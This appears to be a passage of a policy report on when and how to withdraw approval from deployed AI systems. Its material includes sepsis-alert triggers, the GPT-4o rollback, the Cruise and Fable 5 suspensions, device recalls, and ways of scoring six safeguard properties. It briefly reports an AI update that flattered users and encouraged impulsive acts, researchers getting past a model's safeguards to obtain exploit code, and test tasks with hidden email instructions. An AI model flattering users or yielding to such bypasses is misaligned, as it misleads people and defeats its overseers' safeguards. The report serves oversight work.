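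| Fallback | Screening by hand, which nurses practise twice a year |
| Return | The repaired alert runs with its scores hidden and misses fewer than 15 of the next 50 cases |

The first step leaves the alert on because an alert that misses 40% of cases still catches 60%. Switching it off helps only if nurses catch more cases without it, which may be true if the alert has made them less watchful or gives them too many false alarms. The ten-week limit stops a hospital from avoiding the rule by confirming few diagnoses. An alert that still missed 40% of cases would pass the test for return about 5% of the time.

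Some incidents should require action after a single case, such as the software attaching one patient's score to another patient's record.

The batch of 50 is a compromise between acting late and acting on noise. The next table keeps the threshold at 30% and varies only the batch size. Its last two columns assume a fault that doubles the miss rate from 20% to 40%, starting with the first case of a batch.

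| Cases per batch | False triggers | Average time to a trigger | Extra missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About five a year | 2.3 weeks | 5 |
| 50 | About one every 19 months | 5.3 weeks | 11 |
| 100 | About one every 17 years | 10.2 weeks | 20 |

If every trigger switched the alert off for two weeks, the hospital would lose 16 correct warnings for each false trigger. With batches of 20, it would lose about 80 correct warnings a year this way, but it would miss about six fewer cases per real fault than with batches of 50. The hospital could therefore use small batches to decide when to start the extra screening and larger ones to decide when to switch the alert off.

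### A rollback, a suspension and an export order

In three well-known cases, somebody stopped an AI system that was already in public use.

| System | Starting point | Action | Time to first action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o | OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 | OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April | 3 days | The full rollback took about 24 hours |
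| Cruise's driverless cars | A car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 | California suspended two permits on 24 October | 22 days | The suspension had no fixed end |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 | The US government restricted it on 12 June, and Anthropic cut off all users | 3 days | Access returned on 1 July |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update because the test scores and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so there was no threshold for the update to breach. Staff recognised the problem from early use and user feedback.

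OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model itself and had kept the previous version. It first changed the prompt, which reduced the problem overnight, and then fully replaced the model, which took longer. But a trigger fixed in advance would not have helped, because it can cover only what somebody has thought to measure. So a regime also needs someone with the authority to stop a system on judgement alone. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' warnings based on judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good.

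In the Cruise case, the regulator depended on the company for its evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the crash and what the company reported. A human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath and then pulled over to the roadside, dragging her more than 20 feet. When Cruise staff tried to show federal road-safety officials a video the next morning, the part with the dragging did not play. They supplied a copy that day, but the company's written report left out the dragging, and a later report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission. Cruise admitted to submitting a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

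California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) similarly complained in a letter to Cruise, according to KQED, that the company had failed to disclose the manoeuvre that may have injured the woman further. The omission probably explains some of the 22 days, though not necessarily most of them. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation and unsafe vehicles as separate legal grounds for suspension. This is sensible because a regulator that has been given a false account can act on that before it finishes analysing the crash. The department also told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver.

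An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order was an export control that also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted sister model. It cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

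The US order applied only to foreign nationals and, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A graded step is useful only if someone can carry it out, so the parties should confirm that this is possible before they need it.

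It is hard to judge whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique revealed nothing unusually dangerous. The company was defending its own product, but it also described what it tested and which models it compared. Before the models returned, it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

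The government acted within three days of release, but nobody outside it knew what level of danger would lead to an order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and wants a transparent process set out in law. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would rate each method by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find it. This could make decisions more predictable, but the scale would restrain some of the companies drafting it, so a government should set the threshold for action itself.

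### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices provide a longer record. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days.

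These figures do not show how quickly anyone reacted to a fault, because they measure time from authorisation rather than from the first sign of the fault. An American recall can also mean a correction, such as a software update, rather than removal from the market. A low recall rate may mean that the devices work well or that nobody is checking them closely.

Incident reports alone would have been a poor trigger for withdrawing approval. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported problems and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on matching names and may have missed some reports, but manufacturers or regulators probably found many of these devices' faults in other ways. Still, 27% of devices with a report were recalled, compared with 2.7% of those without. Part of that difference is circular, because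 a European safety notice often announces the same corrective action as the recall.

Companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that one common kind of device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled in its first year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. These estimates are uncertain enough that having a study may make no difference.

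An earlier, somewhat higher count comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which found recalls for 60 of 950 devices. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance. When the study ended, 108 remained unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A regime that sets a deadline for starting a recall but not for finishing it can leave a hospital with a faulty device for years.

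Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The company would have to show that its device works, so nobody else would need to gather the evidence, or find the courage, to stop a failing one. However, a good device might lose its clearance because its manufacturer could not afford a study. Hospitals would need several months' notice before a clearance expired, and the regulator would need a way to extend it when patients have no alternative.

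### Who can order a withdrawal

Industry-specific regulators have the clearest powers. The FDA can order a device recall in serious cases, though companies usually start recalls themselves, and California's DMV can suspend a driverless permit immediately. The United States has no comparable general procedure for AI models, which is partly why the government used export law against Fable 5. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that American lawmakers have proposed ensuring that developers can suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise.

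The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to open a structured dialogue with the provider first.

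The Commission has so far used only the early steps. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq.

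On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had formally ordered any model to be withdrawn.

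If the Commission did use this power to protect the hospital's patients, withdrawing the general-purpose model would stop the hospital's assistant along with every other product built on the model, including harmless ones. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can give the provider of a high-risk system a deadline to correct problems such as missing technical documents, and then restrict or withdraw the system if the provider fails to comply. But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

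Developers can act faster than any of these bodies because they don't have to prove a case to anyone. But they can also decide not to act, and a hospital usually cannot force them to. The hospital can still stop using the product, so its trigger for doing so should not depend on the developer's agreement.

### When stopping is impossible or harmful

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for its users in about a day because they used the model through OpenAI's servers. If it had published the weights, it could not have replaced the copies people had downloaded. A regulator can withdraw approval from the organisations it knows about, but it cannot delete those copies either.

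When copies are anonymous, authorities may have to work through distributors. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day how they were limiting the spread of such apps. Removing an app from a store makes it harder to find, but people who already have it can keep using it.

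One advantage of published weights is that a hospital with its own copy of an older version can return to it at any time, whereas a hosting company may stop offering the version the hospital had planned to fall back on.

Stopping a system can also do harm when people have come to rely on it. A small group of organisations had access to Mythos 5 for defending software against attack, and the June order ended that access without warning. Some regained it two weeks later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so even an improvement can unsettle users if it is sudden. Nurses at the hospital who have relied on the sepsis alert for years may be worse at spotting sepsis without it than they were before it was introduced.

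Reliance also weakens the threat of withdrawal. If hundreds of hospitals depend on one alert, the vendor can expect a regulator to hesitate before switching it off. A regulator could first forbid new installations, which puts pressure on the vendor without removing the alert from any ward. The approval should also require a fallback that staff have practised. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only when somebody has shown it works under realistic failure, and an off switch should meet the same standard. A hospital could turn the alert off for one shift, with extra staff on duty, and measure how long nurses take to start screening by hand.

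### Approvals that software can check

Withdrawing approval has no effect at a hospital that never learns of it. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digitally signed certificate for each deployment, which software could check before the system runs. The certificate would identify the deployment and state its permitted scope, any conditions, the expiry date and whether the approval is still in force. It would also contain a content hash of the evidence behind the decision, so nobody could later replace that evidence without detection.

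The issuer could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in the model's performance or a change in the law. Hospitals, insurers and regulators would see the same status. If 300 hospitals used a faulty assistant, the issuer could notify them all with one entry, and their software could apply a restriction automatically.

The proposal would communicate a decision faster but do little to improve it. Someone still has to detect the fault, choose the threshold and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Saparning leaves the thresholds to each jurisdiction and presents a design but no test of it in use. The check only stops software that performs it, so an anonymous copy of an open model would keep running. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could forge approvals or shut down many hospitals' systems at once.

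The designers would also have to decide what happens when a hospital cannot reach the issuer's server. If certificates last 24 hours, a revoked system stops within a day, but an issuer outage longer than a day stops every approved system too. If certificates last 30 days, hospitals can keep using approved systems through such an outage, but a hospital that has lost its connection could run a revoked system for nearly a month. The right period depends on whether it is worse to stop an approved system or to keep running a revoked one. A sepsis alert could reasonably keep running for a few days while nurses prepare to screen by hand, but an agent that can order drugs should probably stop at once.

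## Separate necessary conditions or a single score

Once a hospital has evidence on all six properties, somebody needs a rule for turning that evidence into a decision. Suppose the sepsis alert has a list of approved wards, a good result from an outside test, a named person in charge, a route of appeal and an agreed threshold for switching it off, but nobody counts the cases it misses. A regulator could refuse approval until somebody counts them, or it could score the alert five out of six and approve it.

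### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues favour refusal, as part of a measure they call Verification Coverage. An assessor marks each property 1 if the deployment has it, with sufficient documentation, and 0 otherwise. The hospital would publish the six marks as a profile. The alert gets 1 for scope, checks, accountability, contestability and revocation, and 0 for monitoring.

Under the minimum rule, the approving body looks at the lowest mark. If that mark is 0, the body does not approve the deployment until its owner fixes the gap and an assessor checks again. If the lowest mark is 1, the body may still refuse for other reasons.

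The paper also lets an institution report a weighted sum,

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₆*v*₆

where each *v* is a mark, and the institution chooses weights *w* that add up to 1. With equal weights, the alert scores 5/6, or 0.83. Konrad and colleagues accept this number only beside the profile, because it would be the same whichever property was missing.

The marks are 0 or 1, but some of the measurements behind them are matters of degree, such as the share of queries within the approved scope. The measurement for checks is a curve showing how accurate evaluators remain as a model's abilities approach their own. The paper gives no cut-offs, so somebody has to decide which results count as a 1.

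### When the two rules agree

Suppose every weight is above zero, and a regulator approves any deployment whose weighted sum reaches a pass mark *t*. A deployment with all six properties scores 1, so it passes under both rules. Among deployments that the minimum rule rejects, the highest scorer lacks only the property with the smallest weight, *w*ₘᵢₙ, and scores 1 − *w*ₘᵢₙ. If *t* is above that score, every deployment with a gap fails under both rules. If *t* is at or below it, this deployment passes on the weighted sum and fails on the minimum. The two rules therefore agree on every case only if

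1 − *w*ₘᵢₙ < *t* ≤ 1

With six equally weighted properties, the pass mark has to be above 0.83 to fail a deployment that loses any one of them. If the smallest weight is 5%, it has to be above 0.95. Konrad and colleagues also allow weights of zero. No pass mark works in that case, because a deployment can lose a property with zero weight and still score 1.

With yes-or-no marks, a weighted sum with a high enough pass mark is equivalent to the minimum rule. A lower pass mark makes some properties compulsory and others optional, because a deployment fails if it lacks any property whose weight exceeds 1 − *t*. Say the pass mark is 0.8, checks and revocation each have a weight of 0.25, and the other four properties have 0.125 each. A deployment must then have checks, revocation and at least three of the other four. A regulator who wants that policy should state it in those words, since few hospitals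 would work it out from the weights.

### How an average can hide a failure

The difference between the rules matters more when the marks are graded rather than pass/fail. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) considers software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual measure of such software is the share of characters it gets wrong, which treats a misspelt word in a footnote much like a shifted decimal point in a payment.

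Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on a critical property above one that does not. Suppose the critical property has weight *w*, where *w* is less than 1. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − *w*. System B scores *b* on every property, where *b* is above 0 and below 1 − *w*, so A has the higher average. With six equal weights, A averages 0.83 and would outrank a system that scores 0.8 on everything.

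The proof is correct, but it shows only that this can happen. The problem is also less serious with yes-or-no marks, because System B could rank below A only if it lacked some other property, and the minimum rule would then reject both.

Gilda and Gilda looked for the effect in real rankings, using the scores of 54 language models on the ten tests of HELM Lite, a public leaderboard. They ranked the models by average score and by worst score. The two top fives had no model in common, although the full rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores were lowest in translation, where the best was only about 0.26. HELM Lite measures translation by how closely the wording matches a reference, so even good translations score low. The ranking by worst score may therefore have been largely a ranking by translation score.

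Using the lowest of several graded scores as the overall score makes sense only if a 0.5 means roughly the same on every scale. Yes-or-no marks avoid this problem only because somebody has already compared the scales when choosing the cut-offs.

### Can one property make up for another?

Gilda and Gilda suggest using a minimum for qualities that depend on each other. Fluency, for example, should not make up for falsehood, because a fluent but false answer is still bad. They consider averaging more reasonable for qualities that fail separately, such as a model's performance in English and in Spanish.

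Some of the six properties clearly depend on each other. Counting the cases an alert misses and being able to switch the alert off each achieve little without the other, and both need a responsible person. The minimum rule describes how these three safeguards work.

Other properties overlap. A hospital that monitors an alert very closely in its first months could perhaps accept a weaker test before purchase. Appeals and random checks of refusals both find wrong decisions. Random checks usually find more of them, but don't let anyone challenge a decision. Protecting people's rights is therefore a stronger reason to require an appeals process than catching failures is, and Konrad and colleagues don't separate the two reasons.

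*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) also sets out conditions that can't offset one another. It argues that relying on an AI system's answer is justified only if the system makes its limits clear, users can inspect and challenge the answer, and the system doesn't sideline the knowledge of the people who use it or are affected by it. These conditions are part of a definition of justified reliance, so a philosophical argument can support them. The claim that a regime needs all six properties to catch failures is partly empirical. Supporting it would take evidence that deployments missing one of them do more harm, which a second framework with a similar structure doesn't provide.

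### Five existing regimes

Konrad and colleagues grade how well the rules in five fields provide each property. In the table, a high grade counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.

| Field | Scope | Checks | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
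| Employment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Automated vehicles and infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Criminal justice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The averages support the complaint about single scores. Employment and automated vehicles both get 0.50, but hiring law most needs a way to withdraw a tool, and vehicle regulation most needs a way for bystanders to be heard. A weighted average wouldn't help much, because the ranking would depend on the choice of weights. Medicine would rank above credit if checks had a larger weight than contestability, and below it if they had a smaller one.

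The minimum column is even less informative. It gives medicine, which has one low grade, the same result as criminal justice, which has four. All five fields have at least one low grade, so their minimums would be equal whatever number a low grade was given. A government deciding which field to fix first would learn more from counting the low grades in each. The minimum is useful mainly to someone deciding whether to approve one deployment.

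The table doesn't justify withdrawing approval from every AI system in these fields. It grades the rules around a system, and a hospital may monitor its alert even though the public device files rarely mention monitoring. A low grade can also mean that a safeguard exists but is thin or hard to use, so counting it as 0 is harsh. And because the table contains no outcomes, if all five fields fail, we can't tell from the grades whether the fields are dangerous or the test is too strict.

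Refusing a system is also justified only if whatever replaces it would be better. If a hospital turns off an imperfect sepsis alert, its patients depend on nurses to catch sepsis, and the hospital may never have measured how often the nurses miss it.

### When the assessor makes mistakes

So far the marks have all been correct. Suppose instead that an assessor gets each mark wrong 5% of the time, in either direction, and that the mistakes are independent. A deployment that has all six properties gets six 1s with probability

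0.95⁶ = 73.5%

so the minimum rule wrongly refuses it 26% of the time. A deployment that lacks exactly one property passes only if the assessor gets the five real properties right and misses the gap:

0.95⁵ × 0.05 = 3.9%

If the regulator requires any five of the six properties, it refuses only 3% of sound deployments. But it also approves 78% of deployments that lack one property, mostly because one that has the other five meets the standard even when the assessor makes no mistake.

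Which rule does less harm depends partly on how many applications lack a property. If 300 of 1,000 applications lack one, requiring all six properties refuses 185 sound deployments and approves 12 flawed ones, while requiring only five refuses 23 sound ones and approves 235 flawed ones. The stricter rule is then better unless a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful approval. If only 50 of the 1,000 lack a property, the stricter rule is better only if a wrongful approval does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

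A regulator can reduce the wrongful refusals without dropping a requirement, by checking again.

| Rule | Sound deployments refused | Approved despite lacking one property |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of six | 3% | 78% |
| All six, one check each | 26% | 4% |
| All six, with a second check of every 0, and a pass if the second check gives 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| All six, with two checks of each property and a third if they disagree | 4% | 0.7% |

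The last rule takes slightly more than twice as many checks as the single-check version, but it makes both kinds of mistake much rarer. This is a strong reason to keep all six conditions and put more effort into assessing them, at least where the conditions are worth having.

The calculation depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Suppose that 5% of assessors approve everything and the other 95% are always right. Sound deployments are no longer refused, but a deployment that lacks three properties now has a 5% chance of approval, compared with about 1 in 9,300 if the mistakes were independent. A second check helps only if the second assessor doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

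Shared errors also affect graded scores. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, studied a compliance score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. Evaluators usually measure all three on the same test data, so an unusual sample can push several of them up or down together. The researchers ran simulations in which they knew the true score, and calculated intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time. Intervals calculated as if the errors were independent contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.1% to 97.1% for intervals that allowed for the shared data.

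A company that claims to be just above a legal threshold could therefore be much less sure of it than its report indicates. Taking the minimum of the components reduces this problem when one component is clearly the worst, because the uncertainty then comes almost entirely from that component.

### Comparing the rules in a model

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several scoring rules using their three grades for an audit's independence. Each grade runs from 0 to 3, so there are 64 possible audits. For each one, they calculated the share of faults it would report in its worst category, then checked whether each rule gave the audit more or less credit than that.

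| Rule | Gives too much credit | Gives too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2% of audits | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the three grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full credit only for top grades throughout, otherwise none | 0% | 35.9% |

A weighted sum overrated 90.6% of audits, and averaging is clearly the worst choice if the aim is to avoid overrating them. The minimum isn't clearly the best choice, because the product overrates fewer audits and ranks them slightly better. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read as the level of the weakest part.

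Like their earlier detection figures, these results come from a model, not from real audits. The model also favors the minimum and the product by construction. It calculates detection by multiplying three quantities, two of which can be zero, so one bad grade can bring detection to zero however good the others are. When Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that a company reviewing itself reports 20% of the faults it catches instead of none, the average ranked audits better than the minimum did.

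Their model also shows a problem with setting minimum scores. They suggest an audit of a high-risk system should score at least 2 on every scale. An audit that just meets this standard finds 45.8% of faults in its worst category. An in-house team with different technology and tamper-proof records finds 51.6%, yet it fails the standard because it isn't a separate organisation.

### Caps and geometric means

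Several recent tools try to keep a single score without letting it hide a severe failure. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents from 0 to 100 on ten measures and takes a weighted sum. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent that failed completely on security could still score 92. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other measures is at 29.9 or below.

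The cap applies to each task's score, but the final score is an average across tasks. The cap limited GPT-5's score on two of nine tasks, one with malicious instructions hidden in an email and one with attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Its average over the nine was still 80.6. Applying the cap to the final score as well would lower it to 30.

A cap also makes the total score drop sharply at the threshold. If the other nine measures are perfect, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94, but a score of 29.9 gives a total of only 30. Nag and colleagues ran each task once, with one AI model as judge, so chance could easily decide which side of the threshold an agent landed on.

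A geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, is smoother than the minimum rule. A very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Five scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have an average of 0.85, a geometric mean of 0.68 and a minimum of 0.1. A single 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so with yes-or-no marks it gives the same result as the minimum rule. But with graded marks, a deployment with almost no monitoring could still pass.

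*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's safety and capability scores using a weighted geometric mean. Users of the dashboard can adjust the weight and switch between average and worst-case results. The worst-case result is the model's lowest score on each test item across several rewordings and a simulated work setting, averaged over all items. Scores for 18 models were 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view than in the average view.

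Some of that fall is unavoidable. If a model passes 90% of the time however an item is worded, and the dashboard tries five versions, the model will pass all five only 59% of the time. Its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average even though no version was harder than the others. A regulator that uses a worst-case score has to set the number of attempts per item, because more attempts will tend to make the same system look worse.

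### Minimum levels first, ranking second

Lonkar would separate ruling systems out from ranking them, which a single score usually does together. A system would first have to meet a limit on each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts, missing minus signs or payments attached to the wrong account. A weighted score can then help a buyer choose among the systems that remain. A hospital could use the same method to rule out sepsis alerts that miss too many cases, then compare the rest on price and false alarms.

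This makes good use of both rules, but showing that a system meets the limits takes a lot of evidence. Lonkar wants the upper end of the plausible error rate to be below the limit. As the section on approving specific uses showed, ruling out a 0.1% error rate takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. With seven limits and 95% confidence in all of them together, each limit takes about 4,900 tests. A system whose true error rate is half the limit would still fail at least one of 3,000 tests 78% of the time. A regulator could allow a few failures in a larger sample, which would be fairer to good systems but more expensive.

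In practice, an institution may publish a weighted score and tell people not to treat it as a decision. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for staff at the bank BNP Paribas who review language models before deployment. Its headline score weights resistance to cyberattack at 35%, avoiding toxic output at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. The researchers call the cut-offs between its three bands, 0.40 and 0.70, policy choices. They intend the score as a summary, and reviewers can see the tests behind it.

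That warning is necessary, because a model that scored 0 on toxicity and 1 on everything else would get 0.75 and reach the top band. Leaving out a test can also raise the total. If a model scores 0.2 on privacy and 0.8 on the other three requirements, its total is 0.68, in the middle band. If nobody runs the privacy test, the dashboard spreads its weight over the other three and the total rises to 0.80. The dashboard lists untested requirements, so a careful reviewer could notice the omission. Under the minimum rule, a missing test counts as a 0, so leaving one out can't raise the score.

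### A written safety argument

A regulator can also require a safety case instead of a score. In a safety case, the organisation responsible for a system argues in writing that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and gives evidence for each step of the argument. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and other hazardous installations.

For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that patients on four named wards will be no worse off with the alert than without it. The hospital would then have to argue that the alert works on those wards, that staff will notice if it stops working, and that they can switch it off in time. A small hospital with too few sepsis cases for useful statistics could argue that a failing alert would do little harm because its nurses screen every patient by hand. Under the minimum rule, that hospital would score 0 for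 monitoring regardless of the manual screening, whereas a reviewer reading the argument could decide whether the screening is a good enough substitute.

The flexibility is also the main danger, because a well-written argument can make a serious gap look acceptable. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case's writers had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

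A regime could combine the two methods by asking for a short argument in support of each of the six conditions 1. A hospital that used an unusual substitute for a safeguard would have to persuade an independent reviewer that the substitute does the same job. This would take longer than filling in a form, and two reviewers might disagree, so it suits a sepsis alert better than a tool that drafts letters.

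### Encryption products and bar exams

Both rules have well-established precedents. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A laboratory grades a module from level 1 to level 4 in each of eleven areas, and the overall rating is the lowest of these levels. The certificate can also list areas where the module did better, which is close to the combination of profile and minimum that Konrad and colleagues want.

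The minimum makes sense for encryption because attackers choose where to attack, and strong encryption is little use if they can read the key. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend their minimum in the same way. The argument is weaker for a sepsis alert because illness occurs regardless of gaps in a hospital's paperwork, but a vendor might exploit those gaps. If five properties are enough, a vendor will tend to leave out the most expensive one, which is often monitoring. Most vendors would then have the same gap, and nobody would be looking for the failures monitoring is meant to find.

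New York's bar examination mostly combines its parts into a single score. Multiple-choice questions count for 50%, essays for 30% and practical tasks for 20%, and a candidate needs 266 points out of 400 to pass. A candidate who writes poor essays can make up for them elsewhere. This is reasonable because each part is an imperfect measure of much the same legal ability. If the examiners instead required a separate pass in twelve subjects, and each result had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, they would fail 46% of candidates who knew all twelve.

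New York also requires candidates to pass a separate ethics test and satisfy a committee about their character, and a high mark in contract law can't replace either. The same division could work for AI. An assessor could add up many similar measurements to decide whether the monitoring deserves a 1, and the regulator could still refuse to let good monitoring make up for a missing off switch.

### False precision and box-ticking

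One objection is that any official measure will look more exact than it is. Konrad and colleagues reply that the profile keeps the weakest property visible, and that a company can't raise its lowest score by improving a different property. They would also use independent assessors and publish the assessors' disagreements.

This answers the objection to averages better than the objection to marks. A hospital that reviews fifty cases a week and one that reviews two could both get a 1 for monitoring. Readers may also miss what a clear number leaves out. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent. The sample was small and the researchers didn't test anyone's understanding, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Publishing the date, the assessor and the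 main evidence beside each mark would at least let readers judge how much to rely on a 1.

Box-ticking is the more serious problem. Several of the paper's suggested tests check whether a document exists, such as a monitoring plan or the name of a responsible party. A vendor could write all six documents in a week and get a perfect profile without making patients any safer. The minimum rule may encourage this, because once every mark is 1, further work cannot raise the result.

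A regulator can make it harder by testing what the safeguards do, with the planted errors and practice shutdowns described earlier. These tests cost more than reading a plan. A company can prepare for them too, but preparing to catch planted errors is fairly close to preparing to catch real ones.

### Requirements that depend on the stakes

Requiring all six properties would be excessive for a tool that suggests titles for internal memos. Konrad and colleagues apply the minimum rule to high-stakes uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest different minimum grades for low-risk, high-risk and safety-critical systems. They rightly call these grades provisional. In their model, an audit that just meets the safety-critical standard finds 50.9% of faults in its worst category, while another that fails the standard finds 77.3% in its worst category.

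Requirements that change with the stakes are still necessary for a particular class of use, just as a lorry driver needs a licence that a cyclist does not. The regulator should define the classes in advance and not let the vendor choose, because a vendor that wants to avoid monitoring will describe its sepsis alert as a reminder for nurses.

It would also be safer to adjust the evidence required for each use before changing the list of required properties. A letter-drafting tool could pass on monitoring if a named employee reads twenty letters a month, whereas the sepsis alert would need confirmed diagnoses and a statistical test. If a property doesn't fit a use, the regulator should name a substitute, such as the public reporting channel for automated cars. Otherwise the easiest way to pass after scoring 0 on a property would be to call it "not applicable".

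## Testing the six conditions against real failures

Any rule for combining the six marks protects patients only if the properties behind the marks expose real failures. The table covers eight failures described earlier, and its last column is a judgement. Two of the failures, the Gujarat audits and the Nimrod, did not involve AI.

| Failure | Who found it | How long it took | What was missing | Would all six properties have exposed it sooner? |
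|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot in use outside its design limits | Crash investigators | 16 months after the fatal crash | An enforced limit on use | Probably, and the limit might have prevented the crash |
| False pollution audits in Gujarat | Researchers who repeated the measurements | Up to 13 years after audits became compulsory | Independent checks | Yes, judging by the trial |
| Faults that made Claude's answers worse | Users who complained, then Anthropic's engineers | Weeks | Monitoring | Probably, with daily tests on fixed questions |
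| Epic's first sepsis model | Researchers at a hospital that used it | About three years after release | Independent checks | Yes, if an outsider had chosen the definition of sepsis |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer | 15 months from his chat to the ruling | Monitoring | Probably, if staff had compared its answers with the airline's policy |
| An insurer's badly programmed claims system | Government inspectors who asked for a file | Unknown | Monitoring of refusals | Perhaps, through random checks; appeals had not exposed it |
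| The sycophantic GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI staff | 3 days | A test for sycophancy | Probably not |
| The Nimrod's fire risk | An inquiry after the explosion | 3 years from explosion to report | Real scrutiny of the safety case | Only if the scrutiny was real |

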